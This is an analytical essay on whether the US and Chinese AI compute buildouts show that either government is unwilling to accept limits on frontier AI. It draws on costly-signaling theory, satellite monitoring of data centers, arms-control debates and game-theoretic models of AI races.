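# National compute buildouts and state AI missions as evidence against restraint

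## What spending on computing could reveal about restraint

A national compute buildout is a country's large-scale expansion of the data centers, chips and power supply that artificial intelligence depends on. The United States and China both have one under way. The American effort includes Stargate, a data center venture of the AI company OpenAI and its partners, and the Genesis Mission, a federal program for AI in science. China has state investment funds and plans for a national network of data centers. There is no public record of either government giving up a frontier project, meaning a model, training run or computing site at or beyond the leading edge of its time.

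Spending on computing could be read as evidence of a government's intentions. A government willing to hold back on dangerous AI would presumably have held back on something by now, and the largest visible moves are all towards expansion. Whether that inference holds matters in practice, since neither side is likely to limit its own AI if it believes the other never would. The answer depends on what "holding back" means and on what kinds of act can reveal a government's intentions.

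### Why outsiders watch computing

Data centers are much harder to hide than an idea for a better training method, which one engineer can keep in their head. Training and running the leading models takes warehouses full of specialized chips that use as much power as small cities, according to *AI data centers*, a collection of studies by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. A one-gigawatt site draws about as much electricity as a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

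These sites are also so expensive that they leave more evidence than most other things a country does about AI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the cost at about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, of which $26 billion goes on servers and networks and $12 billion on buildings, land and utilities. Epoch AI estimates that American investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking was 1.4% of the country's economic output in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%.

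Anyone can buy satellite images of these sites. Analysts look for three features that distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. They use the number and size of the fans to estimate roughly how much heat the site can shed, and from that the power its computers draw and the likely number of chips. They usually express the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's performance, so that they can compare sites with different hardware. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers on one building and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit document. Epoch AI thinks about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

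Satellite images also let outsiders check companies' claims about construction. In October 2024, the Emirati firm Khazna announced a giant data center in Ajman, due to be running by the third quarter of 2025. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study from the Federation of American Scientists, compared the announcement with images of the site. In August 2025, part of the main building was still bare foundation. By then, Khazna had moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

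The limits of the pictures matter as much for the question of restraint. FAS concedes that they cannot show the chips inside a building, and Epoch AI often cannot tell who rents a site or what for. Its database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a plausible range from 30% to 79%, and most of its sites are American. Motives are even harder to determine. Epoch's analysts could see that Microsoft had paused the second phase of a Wisconsin site in January 2025, and they took this as a sign of delay, but they could not tell from the image whether the cause was money, engineering or caution. Pictures also cannot distinguish a field where a government decided not to build from any other field.

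Spending on computing is about the best public evidence of how much AI capacity a country is acquiring, but inferring what its government would be willing to give up requires a further argument.

### Three things people call restraint

A country or company shows restraint when it could build, train or use AI but chooses not to, for the sake of a rival's security or shared safety. A country that skips a giant training run because it lacks the chips is not showing restraint, because it was unable to do the run. Nor is a company that drops a site because the electricity costs too much, because its reason was money.

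People use "restraint" for at least three policies, including unilateral and conditional restraint. Unilateral restraint means holding back whatever the rival does. The United States would do this if it banned training runs above a certain size and kept the ban while Chinese laboratories exceeded that size. Conditional restraint means being willing to hold back if the rival verifiably does the same. China, for instance, might keep building gigawatt sites but be ready to stop once inspectors could confirm that the United States had stopped.

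Restraint in use means acquiring powerful AI but not using it to threaten a rival's survival. The United States would show it by training a system that could disable China's nuclear forces and then leaving those forces alone. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study this kind of restraint and ask how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not "trample" them even if it had the power to. They worry that a rival might attack first if it thought the United States was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival and keep that position. They doubt that such a lead is possible, but fear of it could be enough to start a war. They set aside the option of never developing the capability, which they treat as a separate strategy.

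A government can have any one of these without the others. It could race while sincerely wanting a treaty that stops the race, and have no plans to threaten anybody with what it builds in the meantime. Or it could agree to a verified limit on training runs and still intend to use every system below the limit as harshly as it can.

Most disagreement about the buildouts starts from mixing these senses of restraint. One person concludes from the data centers that a government will never hold back, and another replies that the same government would accept a fair deal tomorrow. Both could be right if the first means unilateral restraint and the second means conditional restraint. A third person, who trusts the government to use its power decently, is talking about restraint in how that power is used.

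### Cheap talk

The most obvious evidence of whether a government would hold back on AI is what it says, and the United States and China have both spoken publicly about limits. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that at the White House on September 24, 2026, Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI "under human control" while Donald Trump resisted curbs. The two sides then agreed to hold a regular dialogue on what Trump prefers to call "super intelligence" and to open a channel for serious incidents, though Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it. After a second meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's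 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). As Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side has explained how that would work.

Scholars of international relations call statements like these cheap talk. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo explains that benign and malign actors could equally well take an action that requires no sacrifice, so observers can't learn anything credible about their plans from it. A government that meant to use AI ruthlessly would have every reason to agree that humans should stay in charge. The November pledge also concerns how armies use AI and leaves both countries free to build and train whatever they like, so even at face value it is not evidence of unilateral or conditional restraint in building.

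Talks still have some value. Patell and Guest describe private diplomatic assurances as a textbook case of cheap talk, but they think officials who stress the same aims consistently over a long period provide weak evidence. Governments would also have to negotiate anything more binding through talks.

### Four ways to pay for credibility

A costly signal is an act that reveals a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would lose too much by imitating it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) gives the standard account and describes two ways for leaders to send such a signal. They can tie their hands, by creating a situation in which their own public will punish them if they fail to follow through, or they can sink costs, by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilizing troops.

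Quek (2021), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two kinds of signal differ both in whether the sender incurs the cost now or later and in whether the cost depends on the sender keeping its word. These two distinctions allow four combinations, which left two more kinds of signal that Quek named installment costs and reducible costs. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied all four to AI.

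A sender that ties its hands suffers only if it later breaks its word. One of CSET's examples is a public commitment to test and evaluate AI models. A president who promises on television that no military system will go into service untested loses nothing by keeping the promise, but may lose votes or allies by breaking it. This depends on somebody punishing the breach, and American voters might well forgive a president who gained by breaking a promise to Beijing. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, cites experiments in which audiences punished leaders less for breaking a reassurance to a rival than for backing down from a threat, or didn't punish them at all. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment that found the mechanism can work for assurances too, so the question is open.

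Sunk costs are paid up front and can't be recovered, whatever happens next. CSET's examples include large investments in facilities for testing AI. An observer can reason that only a government that cares about testing would have spent the money. This reasoning is weaker for restraint in how a state uses AI because, as Patell and Guest argue, an aggressive state would gladly spend the same amount to be left alone until it was strong.

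Like sunk costs, installment costs are incurred whatever the sender later does, but they fall due in the future. A system of accounting for the AI chips in data centers would be an example, because somebody has to staff it every year. In Quek's example of an American nuclear base abroad, building the base is a sunk cost and maintaining it is an installment cost. A government may stop paying, so this kind of signal sometimes needs to be backed by a tied-hands promise.

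Reducible costs are the least familiar. The sender pays now and recovers some of the money later by doing what it said it would. CSET suggests investing in more interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect. The extra expense comes first, and later benefits can offset it. Patell and Guest discuss a clearer example, an escrow arrangement in which the United States would hand over valuable assets, get them back if it kept its commitment not to trample its rivals, and forfeit them if it didn't. No government has much experience with anything like this, and the deposit would have to be enormous to outweigh the gains from world dominance.

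Quek also tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read that a Country X had threatened war over territory and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, then rated how likely X was to carry it out. Sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made the threat more believable only at 10, while reducible costs did so already at 2. The participants were ordinary people judging a threat in a made-up dispute, so the result is at best a hint about how a security council would judge a promise of restraint.

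Real acts usually combine several kinds of cost. A treaty on data center inspections would tie both governments' hands, require them to spend money they could not recover on setting up an inspectorate, and commit them to funding it for decades.

### Expensive and costly are different things

A gigawatt of AI computing costs tens of billions of dollars, but it may cost very little in the sense that matters for signaling, whether the signal is a determination to win or something else. Yoder explains that the relevant cost is the net cost to a dishonest sender, one whose aims differ from those it wants others to see. An observer therefore has to estimate what a sender of that type would expect to get back from the spending, and subtract it from the price.

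If the owner of the $38 billion site expects revenue worth $50 billion in today's money, the site is a good investment, and a company would build it whether or not its government wanted to dominate anybody. The outlay is huge, but the expected net cost is negative. This holds even if the site later loses money, because the decision to build depends on what the owner expects. Yoder notes that military spending is similar, since weapons bought to show resolve also help a resolved state win if fighting starts, which offsets part of their cost.

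A government that cancels a planned site saves money, but the cancellation could be among the signals that require the greatest sacrifice, because the government gives up capability it might need against its rival or a third country. Yoder counts passing up easy opportunities to gain power among the main ways states can reassure each other. But peaceful states also lose security by doing this, which makes them slow to send the signal. This is one reason Yoder thinks reassurance is harder than showing resolve.

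AI spending is also harder to interpret because companies do most of the building. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that not all signals are intentional and that firms may see the costs differently from governments. A chief executive who builds to win customers may intend no message to Beijing, but officials there may read one into the construction anyway.

### How far one observation should move a belief

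Even a good signal rarely settles the matter, because some deceivers will send it and some honest governments won't. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable an observation would be if one hypothesis were true than if its rival were. Suppose a government willing to accept a verified mutual limit would very probably build 50 large data centers without one, and an unwilling government would build them with about the same probability. The ratio is then close to one, and seeing the data centers should hardly change anybody's mind about conditional restraint. Cheap talk has a ratio near one for the same reason, while a strong costly signal has a ratio far from one.

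Bayes' rule, the basic formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, puts this in a line:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

H is a hypothesis, such as "this government would stop if its rival verifiably stopped", and E is the observation. P(H | E) is the probability of H once the observer knows E. The left side is the odds on H after the observation, the first bracket is the odds before it, and the second bracket is the likelihood ratio.

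People who argue from the buildouts often work out only half of that last bracket. They reason that a government with no interest in restraint would build a great deal, and observe that both governments are doing so. They also need to estimate how much a government that did care about restraint would have built in the same position, which depends on which of the three senses of restraint H refers to. There is also no known forgone project, meaning one that a government could have carried out or allowed but deliberately did not. How much that absence counts depends on how likely a willing government was to have forgone a project by now, and on how likely the public would have been to hear of it.

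## The case that the buildouts show neither power is holding back

Many American politicians and some specialists in arms control think the buildouts already settle the matter. They reason much as economists do about shoppers, whose purchases are better evidence of what they want than their answers to a survey. The argument has four steps:

1. Friendly statements about AI are cheap talk.
2. Governments reveal their priorities by what they pay for and what they clear out of the way.
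3. The United States and China have both put their largest AI efforts into capacity, meaning chips, power, data centers and the programs that use them.
4. Each should therefore discount what the other says about limits and expect it to keep building.

The events of 2026 fit this well. Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in May but signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). In September they agreed on the dialogue and the incident channel. Both governments' statements describe the dialogue as a chance to "exchange views on risks and benefits", which obliges neither side to build less (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Two weeks after the summit, the Department of Energy announced new Genesis awards for "super intelligence" (that is, AI) in science, bringing the program's first-year total to 297 projects (*Energy Department Announces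 New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

Some evidence also suggests that officials talk differently in private. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites reporters from the news site Axios, who wrote that Joe Biden's senior officials discussed ethics, misinformation and job losses, but that every background conversation came back to keeping China from winning.

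### What officials said when they launched the programs

Trump signed the order creating the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) says America is "in a race for global technology dominance" and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI* (White House, 2025), says one aim is "to win and stay ahead in the AI race".

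The program is more modest than the Manhattan Project comparison suggests. The order directs the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, where AI agents can test hypotheses in fields such as fusion and critical materials. Much of this is "subject to available appropriations", so when Trump signed the order it was closer to a statement than a spending commitment. Money did follow, and *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the mission's chief, Darío Gil, was disputing reports that his office had diverted research funds to it. If those reports are right, they are better evidence of the government's priorities than the comparison is, because the government would have given up other science to pay for Genesis.

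The language at Stargate's launch events was blunter. In September 2025, OpenAI and its partner Oracle invited journalists to their half-built site in Abilene, Texas, to announce five more sites. *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. ‘Stargate’ datacenters* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Senator Ted Cruz told them, "Message number one: America will beat China in the race for AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had a different reason for building. He said "we cannot fall behind" when talking about infrastructure, and complained that all the planned building would not meet demand for ChatGPT.

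Democrats also talk about a race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Maria Cantwell telling a hearing that "we want to win against China", and Biden insisting in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead the world in AI. An official in Beijing who read these remarks would have little reason to expect the next election to change American policy.

Chinese official language on computing is mostly about infrastructure. In April 2026 the leadership placed the national computing network alongside water, power grids, telecommunications, urban pipelines and logistics in a framework of "six networks". *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026), an article from the state news agency Xinhua, says computing has become "as indispensable to the digital age as water and electricity" and never mentions a race with America.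 *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* argues that strong versions of the race story come almost entirely from the West.

People who argue from revealed priorities can reply that a government that puts computing in the same class as drinking water does not plan to turn it off. That is partly fair, but a limit on frontier training would not affect some of the uses Xinhua lists, such as film rendering, autonomous driving and smart finance.

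### How each country's commentators read the other

Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* ("The United States formally launches the Genesis Mission", 2026), a commentary on a Chinese business news site, accepted the Manhattan Project comparison and called Genesis the AI era's version of it. It presented Genesis as an attempt to remake how scientists discover things and to reshape global competition in technology. It also recognized that Genesis was not a project to train a bigger chatbot, which is a more careful reading than the headline suggests.

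The Washington-based Carnegie Endowment (2026) described companies and governments worldwide as spending almost $1 trillion on data centers "with a single goal: building transformative AI", and China as "mobilizing to close the gap". On this reading, China has the same goal as the United States but is behind. The Carnegie Endowment also warned that authoritarian powers that pulled ahead would gain the means for repression at home and military dominance abroad.

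In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, the American research firm Rhodium Group instead reads China as competing mainly on deployment. American export controls have left China short of chips, so it spreads cheap models that are close to the frontier, which also gives it "tech sovereignty", or less dependence on foreign suppliers. A country that builds for self-reliance may be unwilling to depend on American chips but willing to accept a cap on the largest training runs.

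Commentators in both countries tend to treat what companies build as national power. One reason, according to Patell and Guest, is that a government can buy strategic capabilities from companies that remain independent of it. They cite Pentagon awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI as an example.

### Dodge and Hochberg against arms control

The most forceful recent statement of the case comes from Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. (They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the middle of the article from their ideas.)

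Dodge and Hochberg argue that the American and Chinese governments are investing so heavily in AI because it makes states stronger, and that the two want incompatible world orders. They think Beijing favors international rules for two reasons. First, it intends to cheat, knowing that American law would bind American companies to a treaty while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore it. Second, it is behind in models and hardware, so it gains from anything that slows everyone else down.

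They doubt that AI arms control could work in any case. They call it a category error, because arms control counts weapons and caps their number, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability. The same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign "with no inspectable change in inventory". They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty, Soviet violations of nuclear agreements, and Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American program that shared civilian nuclear technology, some of which ended up in weapons programs. They conclude that Washington should deny China chips, chipmaking tools and talent while American industry goes as fast as it can.

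Dodge and Hochberg support only half of the claim that neither power would hold back. They argue that China would not hold back and that the United States should not either. But they expect the United States to keep a treaty if it signs one, which is a large part of why they do not want it to sign. They also note that spending on Stargate has lagged well behind the $500 billion its backers announced, which is a reason to be wary of announcements as evidence.

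I think their position on verification is also hard to keep consistent.

They write that computing time, model weights, engineering talent and electricity are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". Yet their own policy requires governments to track chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access closely enough to keep them from China. They admit that enforcement still has gaps, and cite a review of public tenders that found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. But improving the export controls would also make it easier to check compliance with a treaty.

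### Why willing governments might compete anyway

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of papers commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania. Its contributors broadly agree that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AI.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls in a "dead zone" where states have strong reasons to keep competing even if both would gain from restraint. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft. But civilian and military AI look nearly identical and are used throughout the economy, so an inspector with enough access to tell them apart would also see military and commercial secrets.

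That supports the prediction that both countries will keep building, but it weakens the inference about what they want. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies could escape the dead zone by forming a cartel and agreeing to make military AI recognizable, for instance by running it on distinct hardware.

Two other contributors disagree about speed. Sarah Kreps argues that the dangerous time is the uncertain period before very capable AI arrives, when rivals misjudge each other, and that faster development could be safer if it were reasonably transparent. If she is right, a government could hurry for the sake of stability. Miles Brundage thinks unrestrained competition leads to corner-cutting and eventually to disaster. He points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that allow them to relax safeguards if their competitors do. He is more hopeful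 than Dodge and Hochberg about verification, because only a few firms make the most advanced chips and large training clusters use conspicuous amounts of power.

### How building makes stopping harder

Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that a government that would accept limits on AI today might find them much harder to accept in five years. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the option of restraining AI. Investors are paying for data centers on the assumption that AI will keep improving, so a limit would cost them money. Businesses and armed forces come to depend on the technology, and AI companies grow richer and lobby against restrictions.

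By September 2025, the Stargate project in Abilene had already given some groups a stake in continued growth. Goldman reported that a crew of 6,400 had worked on the site and that Stargate's search for further locations drew more than 300 proposals from 30 states. OpenAI had also arranged to pay for chips over time as its revenue came in, and Nvidia, which makes the chips, had pledged to invest in OpenAI's infrastructure, so both companies would suffer if growth stopped. In China, Xinhua reports that 20 of the 30 leading private computing companies have set up in Inner Mongolia, which uses its wind and solar power to provide computing for the east of the country.

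Some of these interests are weaker than they look. At a planned Stargate site in New Mexico, the county expected 2,500 construction jobs over three years but only 800 permanent ones. Asia Times points out that data centers also lose value quickly and need constant reinvestment. That gives owners a reason to keep lobbying, but it also means a government could slow a buildout by letting old equipment age. Local opponents sometimes win, too. Food & Water Watch's *The Real “AI Race” Isn’t With China* counts more than $130 billion of proposed projects defeated and canceled in 2026, and New York has paused new data centers for a year. These victories show that jobs and tax revenue don't always outweigh local objections, although residents who object to a site's water use are not showing restraint towards China.

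The losses from a limit would also depend on what it forbids. Barnett's proposed agreement would ban training runs above a certain size but let people continue to use existing models. Most data centers could then keep earning money, and the heaviest losses would fall on those who had bet on better models.

### Would they stop if the other did?

The buildouts are good evidence that neither government is holding back unilaterally. They are much weaker evidence about whether either would stop in return for a verified stop by the other, because neither has yet had the chance to do so.

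Some arguments for building even imply that such a deal would matter. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work* attacks a bill in Congress that would freeze data centers above 20 megawatts. It argues that a moratorium "pauses American AI" and that Inner Mongolia or Guizhou would absorb every megawatt America gave up. If America is building because China is, a verified Chinese stop would remove that reason. The Genesis order's talk of "dominance" is harder to explain this way, since a state that wanted dominance would be glad to keep building after its rival stopped.

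Dodge and Hochberg would answer that willingness to stop under inspection is worthless if inspection can't work. Barnett's counterexample is START, the nuclear arms reduction treaties under which Washington and Moscow accepted invasive monitoring despite deep mistrust. Both had spent decades building warheads, and anyone applying the four-step argument to them in 1980 would have expected no such agreement. Dodge and Hochberg reply that Moscow had an extremely poor record of keeping arms control treaties and that AI is harder to count than missiles.

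A better reply from people who hold this view is that neither government has done much to prepare for a deal. Barnett recommends steps that would not commit anyone to stopping, such as recording where AI chips are, developing ways to monitor them and exchanging the locations of major data centers. Brundage thinks effective governance would cost a trivial amount compared with the buildout. A government that hoped for a mutual limit would want this groundwork done early, and a dialogue and an incident channel fall well short of it. Before the September summit, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw a possible opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

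This neglect is stronger evidence against conditional restraint than the data centers are, because a willing government would have had good reason to build them but little reason to skip the groundwork. It is not conclusive, because even a willing government might put off the groundwork if it thought the most dangerous systems were many years away.

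## The case that the buildouts say little about restraint, or leave room for it

People reject the four-step argument for two reasons, and someone could accept either one while rejecting the other. Some think data centers are weak evidence against restraint, because companies and governments would build them for ordinary reasons whatever they thought about dangerous AI. Others accept that the building has a strategic purpose, but think a government can build a great deal and still be willing to stop, or to leave its rivals alone once it is powerful.

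### Ordinary reasons to build

A company that builds a data center usually expects customers to pay for what it produces, as Altman's complaint about unmet demand for ChatGPT suggests. Governments want growth, better science and less dependence on foreign suppliers. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), cites an estimate that AI could be worth $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide. Given potential gains that large, a government with no rivals might still want gigawatts of computing.

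The hardware doesn't show the motive for a buildout either, since a hospital reading scans and a laboratory training a frontier model can rent the same chips.

A government may want a technological lead over its rival without wanting the most dangerous systems. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, distinguish seeking a general technological lead, which they took to be the main aim in American politics, from racing to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. A government might also build mainly to protect itself. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI systems more resilient and develop ways to counter its adversaries' military AI, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

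Ordinary returns can even produce a race between two countries that both think the race is a bad idea. In Abraham and colleagues' model, two countries repeatedly choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. In each round there is a probability 1 − p that one of them develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Otherwise both collect the returns on whatever progress they have made and play again. If the countries commit to one pace until AGI arrives, both can stay at the baseline when:

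((1 − p) / p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

A is the value of getting to AGI first, B is the value of coming second, and c is the loss both countries suffer if either accelerates. The chance that a country at the baseline pace beats an accelerating rival is x. C is what each country earns per round when both stay at the baseline, and F is what a country earns by accelerating alone.

Suppose the danger outweighs the prize, so that the square bracket comes to −2, and each round has a 90% chance of ending without AGI. The left side is then about −0.22. If accelerating alone earns 0.25 more per round than staying at the baseline, the condition fails and each country has a reason to speed up. Both would do so to get better chatbots and factory software, even though they agreed that AGI was not worth the risk. An observer could easily mistake this for a contest for dominance.

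The main objection is that a rival has to plan for what a data center could do, whatever its owner intended. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program built by the private company DeepMind, as a sign of American state power. If Beijing sees a game-playing program that way, it is unlikely to treat a gigawatt data center as purely commercial.

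This objection explains why the buildouts frighten people, but it doesn't make the buildouts better evidence of what a government would agree to. A rival can have good reason to worry about a site and still misread the builder's motives. Ordinary motives aren't evidence of unilateral restraint, but they further weaken the case against conditional restraint, because a government could value growth highly and still accept a verified limit on the few largest training runs.

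### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman's argument against racing to build ASI applies even if the buildouts are part of such a race. They start from what supporters of a race believe, which is that ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. They argue that these same beliefs make racing a terrible idea.

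If ASI could neutralize a rival's nuclear weapons, the rival would have good reason to attack the data centers before the project finished. ASI would also bring a decisive advantage only if its abilities improved extremely quickly, and that would leave its makers the least time to work out how to control it. The few people in charge of a system stronger than any army would also have the same advantage over their own country's courts and legislature.

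Katzke and Futerman conclude that ASI presents a trust dilemma. Each state prefers to hold back if the other does, but prefers to race if the other races. These are their payoffs, where a higher number is better:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 2 |
| United States races | US 2, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

(Their own table prints the unequal outcomes as "2,0" and "0,2", which fits their text only if the state that races alone gets the 2.)

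With these payoffs, a state needs little trust in its rival to hold back. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, then holding back is worth 10q on average, while racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better once q is above one ninth, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be far from perfect and still work. But the numbers are illustrative, and the threshold depends heavily on the value of 10 assigned to mutual restraint. If that value were 3, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival will hold back.

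If Katzke and Futerman are right, both governments could be sincerely willing to show conditional restraint and still build as fast as they can, because neither trusts the other yet. In their example, the United States is on the verge of ASI and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build ASI, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. The United States considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. An inspection system that cut the 20% to 5% would reverse that decision without changing what the American government wanted.

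### Is it really a prisoner's dilemma?

Many people think the race is a prisoner's dilemma instead, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Trust would then be useless, because even a state certain that its rival would stop would keep racing to pull ahead.

Abraham and colleagues show that either description could be right. In a version of their model where each country chooses only once, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, where x is a cautious country's chance of beating a hasty one, A and B are the values of first and second place, and c is the shared cost of hasty development. If x is 25%, A is 10 and B is 2, the left side is 0.25 × 8, or 2. If the shared cost is below 2, each country races regardless of what the other does. If it is above 2, the game has the same structure as Katzke and Futerman's, and mutual caution and mutual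 racing are both stable.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a more pessimistic argument, which assumes that governments care about relative power. It defines a state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so pausing alone always makes the state less secure. The formula leaves out shared catastrophe. A government that thought this way would never give up speed for safety, but whether governments think this way is in dispute.

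*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) includes catastrophe in its model and still predicts a race, because a disaster hurts the country that comes second as much as the one that comes first. If coming first is worth L, coming second is worth S, and both involve an expected loss of D, then the advantage of coming first is (L − D) − (S − D) = L − S. D cancels out, so making the catastrophe worse doesn't deter anyone.

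I find this convincing for a country that knows its rival will go ahead anyway, and Tan assumes that the race is under way and that the rival will accelerate by default. But a verified agreement would change that assumption. If both countries could stop, the choice would be between L − D and a world where nobody deploys the system, and D would no longer cancel.

The online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* works out how likely catastrophe has to be for an agreement to make sense. Let W be the value of winning, D the size of the loss if AI causes a catastrophe, and p the probability of that catastrophe. If nobody builds, both sides get zero. A state that builds alone can expect (1 − p)W − pD, which is negative once p exceeds W / (W + D). That threshold is 50% if the loss is as large as the value of winning, and 10% if it is nine times as large.

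The main question is how bad and how likely the leaders in Washington and Beijing think a catastrophe would be. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that concern is rising. They cite the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries acknowledged catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and the government safety institutes that followed. They concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited. Signing a declaration also doesn't commit a government to act. The buildouts can't settle the question, because a government would build in a prisoner's dilemma, and would also build in a trust dilemma if it distrusted its rival.

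### Holding power without using it

Data centers are even weaker evidence against restraint in use, the kind that Patell and Guest study. The concept applies only where the capacity to threaten a rival's survival exists or might soon exist. A country without powerful AI cannot use it with restraint, so a buildout is closer to a precondition for restraint in use than to evidence against it.

Patell and Guest present this as self-interest. A preventive war with a major power would badly harm the United States even if it won, so the country benefits from making such a war less likely. They note that at some points in the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the ability to win a nuclear war. One of their proposals for AI is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how American models should behave. A country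 could do this without building fewer data centers.

A rival has to predict how the United States would behave with far more power than any government has had. Penalties that look large today could seem trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which new leaders may have different aims, and even the same leaders may become more aggressive once domination is possible.

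Patell and Guest reply that adversaries will probably be unsure whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether it would use one against them. A government that doubts all three may need only modest reassurance to decide against war. It might also expect to catch up later, in which case American promises would have to hold only until then.

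That seems right, but it also means that building makes reassurance harder. Each new site gives Beijing a little more reason to think the United States is on course for an advantage, which removes some of the doubt that Patell and Guest rely on.

### Do close rivals have less reason to race?

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, a model that matched some recent American ones, and many Americans concluded that their country had to race harder. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, argue that the release is a reason to cooperate instead. They compare the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent at mile zero, might reasonably run. But if both runners start together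 and could agree to cancel the race, they should.

The argument depends on states being risk-averse. When two countries are evenly matched, each has a serious chance of being dominated by the other, and neither can make that risk small just by trying harder.

An AI race has no finish line, though, and each extra step ahead may be worth more than the last, because better AI speeds up growth and research, which in turn improve the AI. Goldstein and Salib consider this case and reply that a country already far ahead would have the most reason to race. When rivals are level, the first few steps bring little advantage, and the other side can match them.

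Roussel and colleagues come to nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, the temptation to cut corners is greatest when two states are evenly matched, because a short sprint could decide who wins. They assume that a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and they measure the harm from that catastrophe in multiples of the value of a safe win. In a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas imply that mutual racing between equals is stable as long as the harm is below about 8.9 times that value. If one state is a 90% favorite, the threshold falls to about 1.0 times, since the favorite would rather play safe.

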